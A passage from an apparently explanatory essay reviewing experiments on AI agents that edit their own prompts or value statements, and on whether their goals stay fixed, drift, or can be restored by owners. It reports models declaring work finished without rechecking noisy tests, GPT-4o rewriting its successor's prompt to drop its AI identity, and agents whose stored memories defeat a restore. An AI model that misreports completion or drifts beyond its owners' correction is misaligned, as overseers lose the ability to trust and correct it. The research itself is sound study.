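| GPT-4o | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 19 |
| Total | 9, 5, 2 | 9, 11, 40 |

Across all later revisions, the judge preferred the old answer slightly more often than the new one. GPT-5.1 seems to have made itself worse. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the old prompts produced.

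The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret. The judge changed its verdict in all 20 comparisons when the order of the answers changed, so it picked by position every time. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may be a poor judge. A different model might have detected a difference, but Stroganov used only the model under study as the judge, with and without its prompt. The audit also provides little evidence on whether the Claude models were right to stop, because they made so few later revisions.

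None of the models seems to have considered that its tests might be misleading. Stroganov searched 631 of their explanations, test notes and declarations of convergence, and found no case in which a model repeated a test to see whether the result was due to chance, or treated a difference between two versions as possible noise. The models approved successors, or decided to stop, after single conversations that might have gone differently if repeated. This is fairly good evidence that they lack the foresight that the goal-preservation theorem assumes, whatever their preferences are.

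It is less clear whether the experiment tests an update rule. The model making the edits worked under a system prompt that explained the task, and it looked up its own prompt with a tool, so the edited text informed its next decision but did not necessarily control it. But in the theoretical cases, a Gandhi who has taken one pill uses his changed preferences to decide whether to take the next. Stroganov's models may have stayed close to their trained values partly because they were still using those values to make decisions.

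A declaration of convergence has a similar weakness, because Claude may have learned in training to finish a job and report that it is done. A stricter test would be to give the finished prompt to several fresh copies and see whether any of them changed it. The companies' hidden instructions may also explain some of the differences between models. Stroganov used Claude models to classify many of the prompts and to help write the paper, and he acknowledges that this may have introduced bias.

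### Values revised on the job

An agent's description of its values matters more if it changes what the agent does. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested whether it does with Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any of Stroganov's. An agent spent 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes improving a program, and read a short statement of values at the start of each session. Each of the four statements favoured something different: openness to change, *conservation* (caution and proven methods), personal success, or concern for others. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read irrelevant text of similar length.

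In one task, the program had to draw a polygon that met certain constraints. Every agent with the openness statement ended up using a more flexible search method, while every agent with the conservation statement kept to a column-by-column method. The statements therefore affected behavior, at least in how the agents approached a fixed task.

In these runs, the loop restored the original statement before each session. In another set, the agents could edit the statement and keep their edits for later sessions. The table gives the average final score from ten runs of each kind.

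| Starting statement | Statement fixed | Agent may revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Concern for others | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Personal success | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages fell from about 60,000 to about 20,000. Openness fell and conservation rose by amounts that were unlikely to be due to chance. The other four changes could easily have been due to chance.

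This is what one would expect if revision worked like a contraction. But Liang and colleagues measured the agents' scores, not the distance between their values. In a preliminary reading of the revised statements, they found that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents may all have arrived at similar values, or they may have kept their original values and added practical advice about polygons that obscured them. In the second case, two agents could score alike on this task and still behave very differently on another, which nobody tested. The openness agents still had the highest average score and the conservation agents the lowest, so revision hadn't completely removed the effect of the starting values.

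When the statements stayed fixed, the programs increasingly clustered by statement. After one session, 20 per cent of a program's five closest neighbours, by measures of its code, came from agents with the same statement. After 15 sessions the figure was 33 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent if the statements had made no difference. Differences in program length accounted for much of this clustering, and adjusting for them reduced the final figure to 20 per cent. Each session started with the code from the one before, so an early choice could shape later ones without any change in the agent's values.

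The experiment is only weak evidence about whether agents keep their goals, because the statements told the agents how to work, and their goal of producing a better polygon program never changed. An agent that edits its working style to suit a task is more like Bostrom's paperclip maker switching factories than one losing interest in paperclips. The openness agents did worse after editing statements that had worked well for them. Either they weren't trying to preserve those values or they didn't foresee what the edits would do.

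### Putting the old description back

If an agent's description of itself has drifted, its owner can restore an earlier copy. The first experiment in *Layered Mutability* tested this with agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. The experimenter replaced a cautious description with a decisive one and later restored the original. Another model scored the agents' answers to five difficult requests, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. Restoring the description undid only about a third of the change in the answers. While they had the decisive description, some agents had built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and they kept these memories after the restoration.

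| Agent | Decisiveness | Thoroughness | Fit with its current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised decisiveness by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68 per cent) remained after the restoration. Two agents with the same description behaved differently because of their histories, which is a form of path dependence.

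This doesn't show that their preferences differed. An agent that remembers users asking for quick answers has learned about its users, and a careful agent might reasonably answer more quickly because of it. Like Fred, who asked for a different box once he knew where the diamond was, it may have wanted the same thing throughout. It would be useful to compare it with an agent that collected the same memories but never had the decisive description. The agent also never chose to change what it was like, since the experimenter made the edits and the agent chose only which memories to keep.

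A second experiment used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and 240 answers. It measured how far each answer's meaning was from the original agent's answer, and found that about 78 to 80 per cent of the distance remained after the restoration. But the memories here were 50 short technical questions and answers that the researchers had written, unrelated to either description, so nothing in the restored agent's input came from the time when it had the decisive description. The remaining distance therefore shows that adding these memories to a prompt changes what a model writes. *Layered Mutability* concedes that this experiment can't distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change in context.

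The first experiment modestly supports the warning that restoring a file may not restore an agent that also has memories. An owner who found that MJ Rathbun's file had become combative would also have to check what the agent had stored since the change. Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether errors grow over many rewrites, because each involved only one edit and one reversal.

### Characters that may rewrite themselves

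*MicroVerse* let agents choose how to edit their own values, but they had to survive long enough to do it. The experiment placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they needed water to live. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a fixed profile of its original values and a second copy that it could revise once it had collected enough important memories. It saw both profiles when deciding.

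Nine runs of up to 300 turns produced 111 new moral boundaries, meaning things that a character said it would not do. Of these, 27 were about not deceiving oneself. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The setting may have encouraged this theme, because the characters had to compare an old description of themselves with a newer one and say whether they had changed.

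Another study varied how many important memories a character needed before it could revise its profile. Each of the three thresholds was tested with 25 characters over 40 turns. Five characters revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. On average, the first revision came at about turn 19, 27 and 35 respectively. In all, 67 of the 75 profiles never changed.

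Those 67 can't be counted as fixed points, because many of the characters died or never reached the threshold and so had no opportunity to change. A character called Hale revised his profile five times in one of his nine longer runs, but in six others he died before he could reflect.

*MicroVerse* was also meant to test whether ruthless characters would move towards the helpfulness that training gives a model. If they did, it would suggest that trained values act as an attractor even when the model is playing someone very different. The ruthless characters gained two boundaries that protected others at each of the two lower thresholds, and none at the highest. In one of the longer runs they gained nine boundaries overall, but on balance only one that protected anyone else. These numbers are too small to support the idea. The researchers hadn't yet run a version without assigned characters,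 which they would need to separate the effect of training from those of the story and the prompt.

### Conversations that end alike

Models can also drift without editing anything. Researchers call it *persona drift* when a model gradually stops acting like the character it was given, even though its instructions stay the same.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a related pattern in long conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. When they had no task, the copies tended to discuss consciousness, then gratitude and spiritual themes. Many conversations ended in much the same way, so people have described this ending as an attractor. But only the conversation moves towards it. Each copy reads everything said so far and adds a message in a similar spirit, which makes the next message more likely to go further. Neither copy has chosen what its successor should want, and a new conversation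 starts without the earlier messages.

Claude Opus 4.5 did nothing like this when it could edit its own prompt. It stopped within three rounds in eight of its nine runs, usually with a short list of values such as honesty and curiosity. The comparison is loose because the models are different versions and Stroganov's test conversations lasted only a few turns. Still, these runs don't support the idea that Claude would choose to end up as it did in those long conversations.

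GPT-4o came closer to making such a change permanent. Early in one happiness run, its prompt said that as an AI it didn't experience emotions in the human sense. By round 20 it had dropped every reference to being an AI and was writing about "the boundless dance of existence". The tone resembles that of the Claude conversations, but GPT-4o had written this into the prompt that its next version would read. An agent with a lasting memory could make drift within a conversation persist too, by saving the end of a long conversation and reading it again the next morning.
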